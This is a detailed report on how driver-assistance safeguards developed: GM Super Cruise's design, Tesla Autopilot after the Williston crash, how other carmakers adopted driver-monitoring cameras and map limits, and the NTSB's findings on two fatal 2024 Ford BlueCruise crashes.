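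### The ignition-switch recall

In early 2014, GM began recalling millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. GM employees had known of problems with the switch for years, and the company reorganized its safety work after the recalls. *Automakers Doing More Rigorous Safety Analysis for Vehicle Automation* (Abuelsamid, 2016), an industry analyst's commentary, argued that these reforms led to significant upgrades to Super Cruise. It cited the geofencing, the driver monitoring, and GM's plan to fit Super Cruise cars with rear-wheel steering, which could guide the car to the side of the road if the front steering failed.

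The recall cannot explain where the main ideas came from. Salinger talked about countermeasures for inattention in June 2013, and Insurance Journal's *Not So Fast* (2013) reported in September that GM's system would work only on controlled-access highways. The recall began a few months later.

The recall better explains how carefully GM carried out the ideas. A company that had just paid heavily for ignoring a small part would have had good reason to ask what happens when the steering fails, and to accept a late launch. But the timing is weak evidence here too, since Barra promised a 2016 launch about seven months after the recall started. Reuss and Lie did not mention the recall when they publicly explained the delay, so the link remains Abuelsamid's inference. It would be much stronger if a record from GM's internal safety reviews showed that the map lockout or the backup steering was required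 under the new process.

### What GM said about Tesla

GM did study the crash. In July 2016, three weeks after it became public, Barra said the company would "step back" and consider which technology was in consumers' best interest. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Could Delay GM's Supercruise System* also quoted a corporate source as saying that Super Cruise would not have allowed hands-free driving on a highway with crossing traffic, like the one where the Tesla driver died. Someone at GM had therefore compared the company's design with the facts of the Williston crash more than a year before the NTSB published its findings.

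The Detroit Bureau reported that GM was determined not to repeat Tesla's mistakes. The unnamed executive it quoted stressed the mistake of selling a system still in beta. That concern was about unfinished software, whereas the NTSB later identified overreliance as the problem. The same executive said Super Cruise "won't be ready 'til it's ready," which is almost word for word what Reuss had said in January. The Williston crash gave GM a new occasion to repeat a defense of its schedule that it had already been making.

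Other accounts of Tesla's influence rest on inference. Fox Business' *Why Did General Motors Delay Its Self-Driving Cars?* called GM's executives "probably mindful" of the Autopilot controversy. Abuelsamid wrote that GM's upgrades were an effort to avoid the problems drivers had with Autopilot. Both claims are plausible. More specifically, GM may have learned from the misuse of Autopilot in the three months between Autopilot's release and the January delay. That would be learning from another company's product, but not from its crashes. Even then, GM would have seen little in the videos of Tesla owners that it had not seen on its own test track in 2013.

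### Where Williston could have made a difference

The NTSB's investigation cannot have shaped the original design of Super Cruise, because the board adopted its report on September 12, 2017, five months after GM had published the system's details. The crash itself came early enough to have had some effect on the design, but too late to have prompted the freeway restriction, the plan to counter inattention or the automatic stop. Given the 2014 supplier contract, it almost certainly came too late to have prompted the camera either.

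It is harder to date GM's decision to block Super Cruise on unmapped roads. In 2013, Insurance Journal contrasted GM's prototype with Google's car, which used maps, so the restriction to highways seems to have begun as a limit on what the car could handle. GM must have started work on the map well before the crash. Heeps reported that the mapping company Ushr took three years to develop the production software, which puts the start around 2014 if the work ended near the launch. But using the map to lock drivers out takes only a software rule, which GM could have added or tightened late. Public descriptions of the rule begin in July 2016, when The Detroit Bureau reported that Super Cruise would activate only on mapped roads that GM considered safe. GM might have decided this years earlier and mentioned it only when reporters started asking about Tesla.

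The same uncertainty applies to the strictness of the driver monitoring. The supplier contract shows when GM was planning a sensor, but not when it chose to warn the driver after about five seconds. GM could have shortened the interval after Williston, or kept one that it might otherwise have lengthened to make the car less annoying. A comparison of designs would not reveal the second kind of influence, which could have been important because GM was competing with the more permissive Autopilot.

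GM's public language did change. Scientific American's *GM Focuses on Safety in Driverless Vehicle Announcement* reported that Barra told an audience in 2014 that on a congested road "you can let the car take over," although GM also stressed that drivers had to stay attentive. By late 2016, Cadillac's president was calling the system "supervised driving." When GM published the design in April 2017, Walkup said that hands-free driving was technically possible on other roads, but that the narrower approach was best for building "consumer and regulatory confidence." He did not mention Tesla, but the fatal crash at Williston and the federal investigations that followed had made that confidence harder to win. If the crash affected GM's reasoning, it was most likely through this concern for confidence.

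## Which safeguards spread to later driver-assistance systems

By 2026, BMW, Nissan, Toyota and Ford had all followed GM in selling hands-free systems that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. The road limit hardly spread beyond hands-free systems, since carmakers generally let drivers use hands-required steering on almost any road with clear lane markings, as Tesla had in 2016. GM and Rivian have also opened many more roads to hands-free driving, including roads with oncoming traffic. Cameras spread more widely, and Ford, GM and Tesla now also use them when the driver's hands are supposed to be on the wheel.

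### Ten systems compared

The table covers only Level 2 systems, so it leaves out Level 3 systems such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which let the driver stop watching the road under certain conditions.

| System | Launch | Driver monitoring | Map limit | Top hands-free speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | October 2015 | Torque; cabin camera added from 2021 | None | Hands required |
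| GM Super Cruise | Autumn 2017 | Camera | Mapped roads, at first only divided highways | 85 mph at launch |
| BMW hands-free driving | 2018; highway speeds from 2022 | Camera | Mapped divided highways (2022 version) | 40 mph, then 85 mph |
| Nissan ProPILOT 2.0 | September 2019 (Japan) | Camera | Mapped expressways | Not in the launch announcement |
| Toyota/Lexus Teammate | April 2021 (Japan) | Camera | Mapped highways | 25 mph in the traffic-jam version |
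| Ford BlueCruise | 2021 | Camera; torque as well in hands-required mode | Mapped highways in hands-free mode only | 80 mph |
| Rivian hands-free driving | 2025 | Camera | Approved freeways, then most marked roads | Unclear |
| Volkswagen Travel Assist | 2019 | Touch-sensitive wheel | None | Hands required |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Steering Assist | Before 2017 | Torque, later a touch-sensitive wheel | None | Hands required |
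| Volvo Pilot Assist | Before 2017 | Steering wheel; cameras added in the EX90 from 2024 | None | Hands required |

Lockouts, which deny the system to a driver who has ignored its warnings, are harder to compare because carmakers tend to give the details only in the owner's manual. GM's rule has hardly changed. Cadillac warned in its guide to the 2018 CT6 that once the car had stopped for an unresponsive driver, Super Cruise would be unavailable until the next ignition cycle. Chevrolet's *How to use Super Cruise*, which covers models up to 2027, gives the same rule. If a Ford driver ignores every alert, the car slows to about 6 mph or stops, depending on whether it detects the lane lines. GM did not originate the lockout, since Tesla's one-hour version predates Super Cruise by a year.

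### What the six recipients changed

In 2017 the six carmakers on the NTSB's list all relied on steering-wheel torque alone. BMW has changed the most since then. BMW Group dates its first hands-free driving to 2018, at speeds up to 40 mph, which in practice meant traffic jams. In November 2022, AutoBuzz.my's *BMW rolls out hands-free highway driving in US, powered by HD maps* reported that a version for speeds up to 85 mph was coming to the United States and Canada, starting with the new 7 Series. BMW's *Highway Assistant* terms restrict the system to divided roads and warn that it depends on high-definition map data. BMW Group says the system's camera tracks the driver's gaze, eyes and head movements.

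BMW introduced its first hands-free system the year after it received the NTSB's letter, so the letter probably didn't prompt the system. BMW's 2022 system came late enough for the NTSB's findings to have shaped it, but GM had been selling a similar product for five years by then, and BMW could have copied that instead.

Nissan launched its first ProPILOT in 2016, on a minivan in Japan, and by 2019 had put it in more than 350,000 vehicles. *Nissan's ProPilot 2.0 driver assist allows hands-off highway driving* (2019) noted that the first version still required a hand on the wheel. It also had no camera watching the driver. Axios' *What we're driving* reported that Consumer Reports rated Super Cruise above the systems from Tesla, Nissan and Volvo because only Super Cruise had one.

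Nissan announced ProPILOT 2.0 in May 2019. The system used a three-dimensional map and a camera, which was on the instrument panel, according to New Atlas. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel while the car stayed in one lane, but they had to put both hands back on it and press a switch to confirm before the car passed a slower vehicle. Nissan ruled out hands-free driving on expressways with two-way traffic, on winding roads, in merging lanes, around tollgates, and in tunnels without a GPS signal.

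ProPILOT 2.0 appears to do nearly everything the NTSB asked for, but Nissan at first offered it only in Japan, on the Skyline sedan. Willems (2019) pointed out in *Nissan's ProPilot Aims to Get Your Hands Off the Wheel* that the Skyline was sold in America as the Infiniti Q50. The Q50 was on the NTSB's 2017 list, so Nissan had built both safeguards into the Japanese version of a car the NTSB had singled out, without offering them to American buyers. It did not bring ProPILOT 2.0 to the United States until it sold the electric Ariya there a few years later. If the NTSB's letter had been the main reason for the new design, the American car would have been the obvious place to start. Nissan's announcement does not mention Tesla, the NTSB or any crash.

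Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz took a smaller step by replacing torque sensing in many models with a steering wheel that senses touch, Volkswagen with Travel Assist in 2019 and Mercedes-Benz from about 2020. A touch-sensitive wheel can detect a light grip that a torque sensor would miss, so attentive drivers don't have to jiggle the wheel to silence a warning. But touch sensing has the same weakness the NTSB had criticized in torque sensors, so the change could make the system more pleasant to use without making it much better at detecting a distracted driver.

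Volvo Cars announced in March 2019 that it would put cameras in its cars to detect distracted and intoxicated drivers, and in 2024 it began delivering the EX90, which has two. Volvo was trying to prevent crashes of every kind, so it intended the cameras to work whether or not Pilot Assist was on. This may protect more people than monitoring drivers only during partial automation, but it makes it less likely that Autopilot inspired the cameras.

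### Tesla's camera and the 2023 recall

Tesla never formally answered the NTSB, but in 2021 it too began monitoring drivers with a camera, using the cabin camera above the mirror in newer cars to detect inattention while Autopilot was on. Autopilot still required hands on the wheel, so the camera did not need to replace the torque sensor.

A larger change followed a new investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021, after a series of Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added attention checks when drivers used Autosteer off limited-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show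 they were paying attention.

Even after the recall, Tesla did not use a map to block the system on unsuitable roads, so a driver could still have switched it on at Williston. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. Tesla made its changes after years of crashes in its own cars and under pressure from an agency that could order a recall. The other carmakers added their cameras and maps without that pressure, which leaves open what else could have prompted them.

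### The road limit stayed with hands-free driving

Ford provides the clearest comparison because BlueCruise has both hands-free and hands-required Level 2 modes in the same car. The hands-free mode works only on mapped, limited-access highways, at up to 80 mph. The hands-required mode works on any type of road, at up to 113 mph, as long as the lane has visible markings and isn't too narrow or too sharply curved. The NTSB found that if the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode instead of handing back the driving.

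Ford also set tighter limits on BlueCruise than on its lane-centering system in Europe. In an October presentation for Ford of Europe, Nold (2023) described a lane-centering system that worked at up to 180 or 200 km/h (112 or 124 mph), depending on the version. BlueCruise worked only on approved sections of divided highway and only up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

GM also ended up limiting only hands-free driving to mapped roads. It had used its map for years to keep drivers from using Super Cruise, its hands-free system, on other roads. It did not apply that limit to Hands-On Steering Assist, a hands-required mode it added to some 2026 and 2027 models with Super Cruise. According to Chevrolet, drivers can use the mode on most roads with visible lane markings, including where Super Cruise is unavailable.

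In 2017 the NTSB asked for road limits on hands-required systems, the kind the driver in the Williston crash was using. Carmakers instead put the limit on hands-free systems, which Tesla did not yet offer. There is a case for a looser rule on hands-required systems, because a driver holding the wheel can correct the steering sooner, and may pay more attention, than one whose hands are off it.

The gap matters because hands-required systems are much more common than hands-free ones. The NTSB cites an industry study in which 54 percent of 2023-model cars from nine large automakers had lane centering, and therefore Level 2 capability. By August 2026, GM had sold hands-free cars for almost nine years, longer than any other automaker. It had nearly 750,000 Super Cruise vehicles on the road, a small fraction of the number of Level 2 cars Americans buy in a single year.

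Driver-monitoring cameras spread to modes that require hands on the wheel. Ford's system checks both steering-wheel torque and gaze in this mode, and GM's new mode works only when the driver is holding the wheel and the system detects that they are paying attention. Ford's first hands-off warning comes after 15 seconds, and its first eyes-off-road alert after 5. In the Delray Beach crash, the Tesla detected no torque for the last 7.7 seconds, so a 15-second warning would have come too late. A gaze alert might have come before the impact if the driver had been looking away that whole time, but it would have left him less than 3 seconds to react.

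### Why hands-free cars got cameras and maps

The simplest explanation for the cameras is that torque sensing can't monitor attention when drivers are allowed to take their hands off the wheel. Nold's slides show that in BlueCruise, Ford switched off the torque-based hands-off warnings and used the driver-facing camera to monitor engagement. This explains why GM, BMW, Nissan and Ford all chose a camera, and why Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz could do without one in their hands-required systems. It also fits the later spread of cameras, because a car that already has one can use it in hands-required mode at little extra cost.

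This explanation fits Tesla less well, because it added camera monitoring to a hands-required system, and Volvo, because it was concerned about drunk drivers. It also leaves open how strict a camera-based system should be, since a company forced to install a camera can still let the driver look away for two seconds or for ten.

Maps also help these cars drive, as GM's did. HERE, BMW's map supplier, provides road geometry and traffic signs for each lane. Nissan's exclusions also look mostly like limits on what the car could handle. A car without GPS in a tunnel may lose its position on the map, whatever the driver is doing. The ban on expressways with two-way traffic looks more like a judgment about risk, since those roads may be well mapped and clearly marked.

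Suppliers helped the technology spread between carmakers. HERE was one such supplier, and Hitachi was another. Hitachi's *Advanced driver assistance ECU and high-definition map position unit adopted* (2020) announced that the Skyline was the first car to use its map-positioning unit, along with its driver-assistance computer. Ford bought its map from an outside company and needed a special tool from its camera vendor to read the driver-monitoring data after the 2024 crashes. Some suppliers also linked competing carmakers, since a company that has paid to scan a country's highways has an incentive to sell the map to more than one of them. In 2019 Dynamic Map Platform, a Japanese company that provided maps for ProPILOT 2.0, agreed to buy Ushr, which had mapped the highways for Super Cruise.

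This would produce similar designs at several companies even if none of them had read a crash report. The crashes could still have been a cause, because suppliers could have used Autopilot's problems to sell their cameras, and a carmaker worried about Autopilot would have been easier to persuade. In that case, carmakers would have learned from Tesla indirectly, through their suppliers. Proving this would take sales presentations or purchasing records from 2016 to 2019, which companies rarely publish.

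The evidence for liability as a motive is weaker. *A Chicken in Every Pot and A Robot Car In Every Garage*, a 2018 commentary from the law firm Wiley, argued that GM's caution should help it avoid crashes like the one at Mountain View, which hurt the public's view of the technology and the credibility of the companies behind it. The commentary added that new federal or state laws on automated driving were unlikely to affect such a limited system. Wiley's lawyers were outsiders explaining why GM's choice was sensible, and they didn't claim to know GM's reasons. A strong fear of lawsuits should also have led carmakers to restrict hands-required steering, the kind of system in use when the Tesla drivers died.

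European rules came too late to explain why carmakers first installed cameras to monitor drivers. The EU's rule on distraction warnings took effect for new models in 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026, but GM, BMW, Nissan and Ford were already selling systems with these cameras by 2024. The rules now give carmakers a reason to put cameras in cars that require hands on the wheel, and they may already have affected the timing of warnings in America. Ford's 15-second hands-off warning matches the interval in the earlier United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems. No American standard required that interval, but using one setting worldwide would have been cheaper than developing two.

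Journalists compared the new systems with Autopilot. Willems contrasted Nissan's approach with the "free-for-all that was, and in some regards still is" Tesla's system. Such comparisons gave carmakers a commercial reason to look more careful than Tesla, and the crashes had done much to make that valuable. But this influenced marketing as much as engineering, and it would have favored a visible camera over a less visible limit on steering assistance that requires hands on the wheel.

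### Hands-free driving on more roads

GM and Rivian have since relaxed the road limit. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* described a network for 2021 and 2022 models of more than 200,000 miles, all on roads separated from opposing traffic. GM started adding undivided highways in 2022, and Chevrolet now puts the network at more than 600,000 miles of divided and undivided highways. Chevrolet's *Troubleshooting Issues with Super Cruise* lists the CT6, XT6 and Bolt EUV as limited to the older network of divided highways, about 219,000 miles.

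After the Williston crash, a GM source said that Super Cruise would not work on a highway with crossing traffic. Super Cruise now works on some undivided highways, which normally have junctions where a truck can turn across the lane. GM still chooses and maps each road before allowing hands-free driving there, and still monitors the driver with a camera.

GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) attributes the expansion to time and extensive testing, and presents the product as a way to make driving more comfortable. GM also reports more than a billion miles driven with Super Cruise. Those miles could justify using the system on more roads, but most of the early ones were on divided highways, where the car never encountered a vehicle turning across its path.

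Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, launched hands-free driving in 2025 on 135,000 miles of approved freeways. In December, a software update expanded it to more than 3.5 million miles of roads in the United States and Canada. Rivian (2025) told owners that Universal Hands-Free works on and off highways and that "if the lane lines are clearly marked, you can engage it." Tesla applied nearly the same condition to Autopilot at the time of the Williston crash, but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

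Rivian expanded where its hands-free system works more than what the system can do. O'Kane (2025) reported in *Rivian rolls out new 'Universal Hands-Free' driving feature* that the system does not slow or stop for traffic lights or stop signs, make turns or follow a navigation route. A driver with both hands off the wheel on a city street therefore has to notice each red light and brake for it. Rivian did keep driver monitoring. According to release notes collected by Rivian Roamer, the feature relies on what Rivian calls Driver Attention Detection to confirm that the driver is watching the road. Without the freeway limit, more depends on how well that detection works.

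Ford has kept hands-free BlueCruise on limited-access highways, where it says the system covers 97 percent of the North American network. Ford has expanded BlueCruise by adding features, and reports that each major update has increased use. BMW has kept its hands-free system on divided roads but is extending where it works on them. After receiving approval under new European rules for driver-assistance systems, BMW announced that hands-free driving would continue across interchanges and to the ends of exit ramps.

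Some companies also want to relax the requirement to watch the road. GM plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system in 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ and initially only on highways. The system would go beyond Level 2 because the car would drive without a person supervising it. Tesla has moved in this direction while remaining at Level 2. In December 2025, Elon Musk said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, although most US states ban texting while driving. He had argued earlier that strict monitoring led people to switch the system off to use their phones, which he said was more dangerous.

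Rivian opened its system to more roads because customers had asked for it. That is an ordinary reason to improve a product, but it suggests that the company had treated the freeway limit as a stage in development. To lift a limit adopted because of the Williston crash, a carmaker would first have had to explain how its cars would handle a truck turning across the road.

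## The Ford BlueCruise crashes as a test of the copied safeguards

Ford's BlueCruise had both safeguards the NTSB requested from six other carmakers in 2017. A map confined hands-free driving to certain highways, and a camera followed the driver's gaze. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered to avoid the crashes.

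The cars recorded the gaze camera's measurements before each impact, so investigators could compare the driver's behavior with the software's rating of it. In both cases the software rated the driver as attentive. The two crashes show how a driver can stop supervising the car without setting off the alarm, though they can't be used to estimate how many other crashes the map and camera prevented.

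### The gaze camera and its timer

Hands-free BlueCruise works on mapped highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, where lane widths and curves must fall within the system's limits. To switch it on, the car must be centered between two visible lane lines, and the driver must look at the road and apply a little force to the steering wheel. The driver can then let go, and a camera on top of the steering column takes over monitoring them.

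The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the center screen, a side window or the footwell. Only a gaze at the windshield counts as attentive. After 5 seconds of looking anywhere else, the driver gets an alert. A driver looking at the instruments sees a message there, and a chime follows 3 seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. A driver looking elsewhere gets the message and the chime together. If the driver continues to look away, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually brakes.

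The weakness is in how the timer resets. According to the NTSB, a single forward look of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole trip. That driver would look away from the road 96 percent of the time and never get an alert.

The NTSB still considered Ford's design better than relying on steering-wheel torque alone. It also called the map limit beneficial, because the limit does not depend on drivers obeying the manual.

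### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford east in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. He was heading home to Houston and following the navigation system's directions to a charging station. BlueCruise held the car at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, and the Ford hit it from behind, killing the Honda's driver.

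The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Alcohol may have been the reason, since its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. Stopping there was dangerous, but the Honda was not hard to see. The road was straight and lit, some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and a driver approaching at the Ford's speed could see it for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without even cruise control, had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

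The Ford driver received two alerts in the last half minute, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. Both alerts ended when he looked back at the road. The camera recorded what he did in the last 5 seconds. The distances below assume a steady 74.7 mph, the speed at impact.

| Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
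|---|---|---|
| Center screen | 1.4 seconds | About 550 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | About 390 feet |
| Center screen | 1.6 seconds | About 350 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | About 175 feet |
| Center screen | 1.0 second | About 130 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | About 20 feet |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 seconds and at the road for 1. Every look at the road reset the timer, so it never passed 1.6 seconds and the car gave no further alert. The software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

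The driver probably had enough room to stop only at the first of his three glances at the road. From 390 feet, he could just have avoided the Honda if he had reacted within 1.5 seconds and then braked as hard as the car allowed. By the second glance, he was too close to stop, although he might still have steered around the Honda.

A driver who sees the road for 0.4 seconds also may not understand what is on it. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people who watched brief driving scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time when hazards were rare. A stopped car on a quiet interstate is a rare hazard, and from behind it looks much like a moving one until it begins to grow in the driver's view, which takes a moment of watching to notice.

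In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by the board, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The drivers were steering for themselves, so the figures may not apply exactly to someone supervising automation.

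Each of the three glances at the screen was shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car electronics recommend for a single glance away from the road, but together they were dangerous. Counting the two earlier alerts, the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Ford's timer reset each time he looked up, whereas Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, requires a top-rated system to add up repeated glances.

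After the crash, the driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this, since he had kept looking up and the car had stopped warning him. Police saw no signs of intoxication. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he understood the system and had come to rely on it too much.

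It is less certain that a better timer would have saved the Honda's driver. Two alerts in 21 seconds had not kept the Ford driver's eyes on the road, and a third might have prompted only another short glance. But the reset rule prevented an alert during the last 5 seconds that might have made him look up for longer.

### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

At 3:16 a.m. a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone where the speed limit had dropped from 55 mph to 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and killed both men, the Prius driver as he stood beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver as he was getting out of it.

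The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter at the time of the crash, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the crash contained 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, about 0.105, then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 grams per deciliter an hour.

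The evidence on cannabis is weaker. A laboratory found 7 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, in her blood, but nobody had documented when the sample was taken. In an occasional user that level may indicate use within the past several hours, but in a frequent user it can persist long after the effects have worn off. The NTSB therefore said only that cannabis may have worsened her impairment.

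She had switched to hands-free mode 86 seconds before the impact. She received an alert to look at the road 26 seconds before the impact, and the car recorded her doing so 3 seconds later. Throughout the last 5 seconds, the camera recorded her gaze on the windshield, and the software rated her as attentive with high confidence. Ford had designed the camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment, so the system would rate a drunk driver who faced forward as attentive.

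The camera also saved one picture, taken 2 seconds before the impact. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently on the steering wheel. Her left thumb is wrapped around a dark object with curved edges, mostly out of the frame, which looks like a phone held at the top of the wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never got access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

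### The phone test

In November 2024, investigators went to a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, to test whether the camera system could register looking at a phone as looking at the road. They connected a screen to a parked 2022 Mach-E to show how the software classified each gaze. A volunteer sat in the position visible in the crash photograph, holding a phone so that only its bottom edge appeared in the camera's view. He then looked in turn at the phone and at markers on and just below the windshield.

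When he looked at the phone, the software classified him as looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. It was much better at recognizing when he looked at the dashboard below the windshield. It was also correct when he looked at a marker at the top of the steering wheel with no phone in the way.

The error occurs because the camera, which sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It measures the direction of the driver's eyes, which is nearly the same whether the driver is reading a phone there or watching the road.

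The test used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver, in one stationary car. It shows that Ford's system could miss a phone held there, but not that the driver was reading one. The NTSB was careful to say that the limitation "would have permitted" her to use a phone without an alert. It also inferred that she held the phone there to avoid alerts, which is harder to establish because she might have held it high for comfort.

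The San Antonio crash is a better test of the safeguards than the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver was apparently sober and familiar with the system, and the camera correctly recorded where he was looking. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed that night even in an ordinary car, and the NTSB could not determine how well she knew BlueCruise. Her crash is more useful as evidence of what the camera could not detect.

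### Why neither car braked

Two systems could have slowed the cars. The first was adaptive cruise control, which Ford had programmed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the rule does not cover one that they have tracked as it slows to a stop.

Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice to prevent false alarms. Sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles. A fast car has to begin braking while an object is still far away, when such mistakes are more likely. Braking hard for an overpass at 70 mph may cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. Ford added that it believed its handling of this risk was consistent with the rest of the industry.

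The tradeoff is real, but Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, normal speeds on many American highways, drivers could take both hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph cutoff. An owner who had often felt the car slow behind other traffic had little reason to suspect the cutoff existed.

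The second system, automatic emergency braking, had no such cutoff for vehicles and was switched on in both cars, but it needed much stronger evidence before braking. The camera and radar had to agree on a hazard with a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Forward-collision warning, which only alerts the driver, needed less.

In Philadelphia, the recorder saved what the sensors had detected in the last 2 seconds:

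- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before the impact, they were tracking a moving vehicle about 230 feet ahead and to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars.
- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before the impact, they registered no vehicle ahead.
- At 0.4 seconds, they registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0.
- In the last 0.2 seconds, the car requested a collision warning. Nobody knows whether it sounded, and it would have come too late anyway.

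The forward camera never identified a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar alone. Removing the cruise-control cutoff would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because the car could not have slowed for something it had not yet detected. The module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash, so it is unknown whether the sensors ever detected the Honda.

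Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. The board agreed that both crashes were probably beyond what the technology could handle. The failure to brake was therefore more a known limit of the product than a defect in the two cars, and Ford relied on attentive drivers to compensate for it.

From September 2029, a federal standard will require new cars to have more capable emergency braking. It must prevent the car from hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car able to stop from 62 mph must start braking about 146 feet away. If the Ford in San Antonio had started braking at that distance from 74 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to a study the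 board cites, that would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. But the standard does not specify how much a car must slow down when traveling above 62 mph, so a manufacturer could comply with braking that reduces the risk much less.

### Faults in combining the systems

The Mach-E had several features that could have made BlueCruise safer, but Ford did not require drivers to use them together. Emergency braking came on each time the car started, but a driver could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done this, but the NTSB objected to the option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver is most likely to be inattentive.

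Speed was a more serious problem because it contributed to the deaths in Philadelphia. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed-limit signs with the forward camera, compares them with the map and adjusts the car's speed. It was optional during hands-free driving, and it let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

Ford's recorders did not store whether this feature was on, so investigators had to infer it. In Philadelphia, the car's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph, but the camera's reading overrides the map, and the 45 mph signs were clearly visible. With the feature on, the car should therefore have gone no faster than 65 mph, even at the maximum tolerance. It was going 71 to 72 mph, so the NTSB concluded that the feature was off. Requiring the feature would have helped only a little if the driver had chosen the maximum tolerance, because the car would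 still have entered the 45 mph zone at 65 mph.

Slowing to the 45 mph limit could have allowed more time to see the stopped Elantra, which was visible from at least 524 feet away given the curve and slope of the road. A car covers that distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and almost 8 at 45. The Genesis blocked part of that view, but the recording is too short to show for how long. Emergency braking would also have been more likely to work, since the Mach-E had performed well in tests at lower speeds. The NTSB thought that at 45 mph the car would probably have warned the driver sooner or reduced the severity of the crash.

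The lanes in the work zone were 11 feet wide instead of the usual 12, which was still within Ford's limits, so BlueCruise still allowed hands-free driving. It did not lower its maximum speed there or shorten the time a driver could look away. The map marked Interstate 95 as a suitable highway, but that night part of it had narrow lanes, almost no shoulder and a lower speed limit.

### Probable causes and recommendations

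The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond. In San Antonio, it blamed distraction, probably by the navigation display, due to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. In Philadelphia, it blamed alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed that distraction to overreliance on the system and misuse of it, and listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

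The board listed the gaze camera's weaknesses among its findings but not in either statement of probable cause. In Williston, by contrast, it said that part of the cause was that Autopilot had let the driver disengage for long periods. The difference is defensible, since Ford's system did interrupt both drivers in the last half minute before the crashes. The case against Ford's driver monitoring therefore rests more on what the system would have allowed than on proof that a stricter one would have prevented either crash.

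The board made six new recommendations, four of which deal with the design of these systems:

| Recommendation | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering how safety features work together, how design keeps drivers engaged, and maximum speeds that match what the system can handle |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that counts accumulated glances, detects objects in the line of sight and alerts drivers sooner |
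| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, and use Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control with suitable speed tolerances, in new vehicles |

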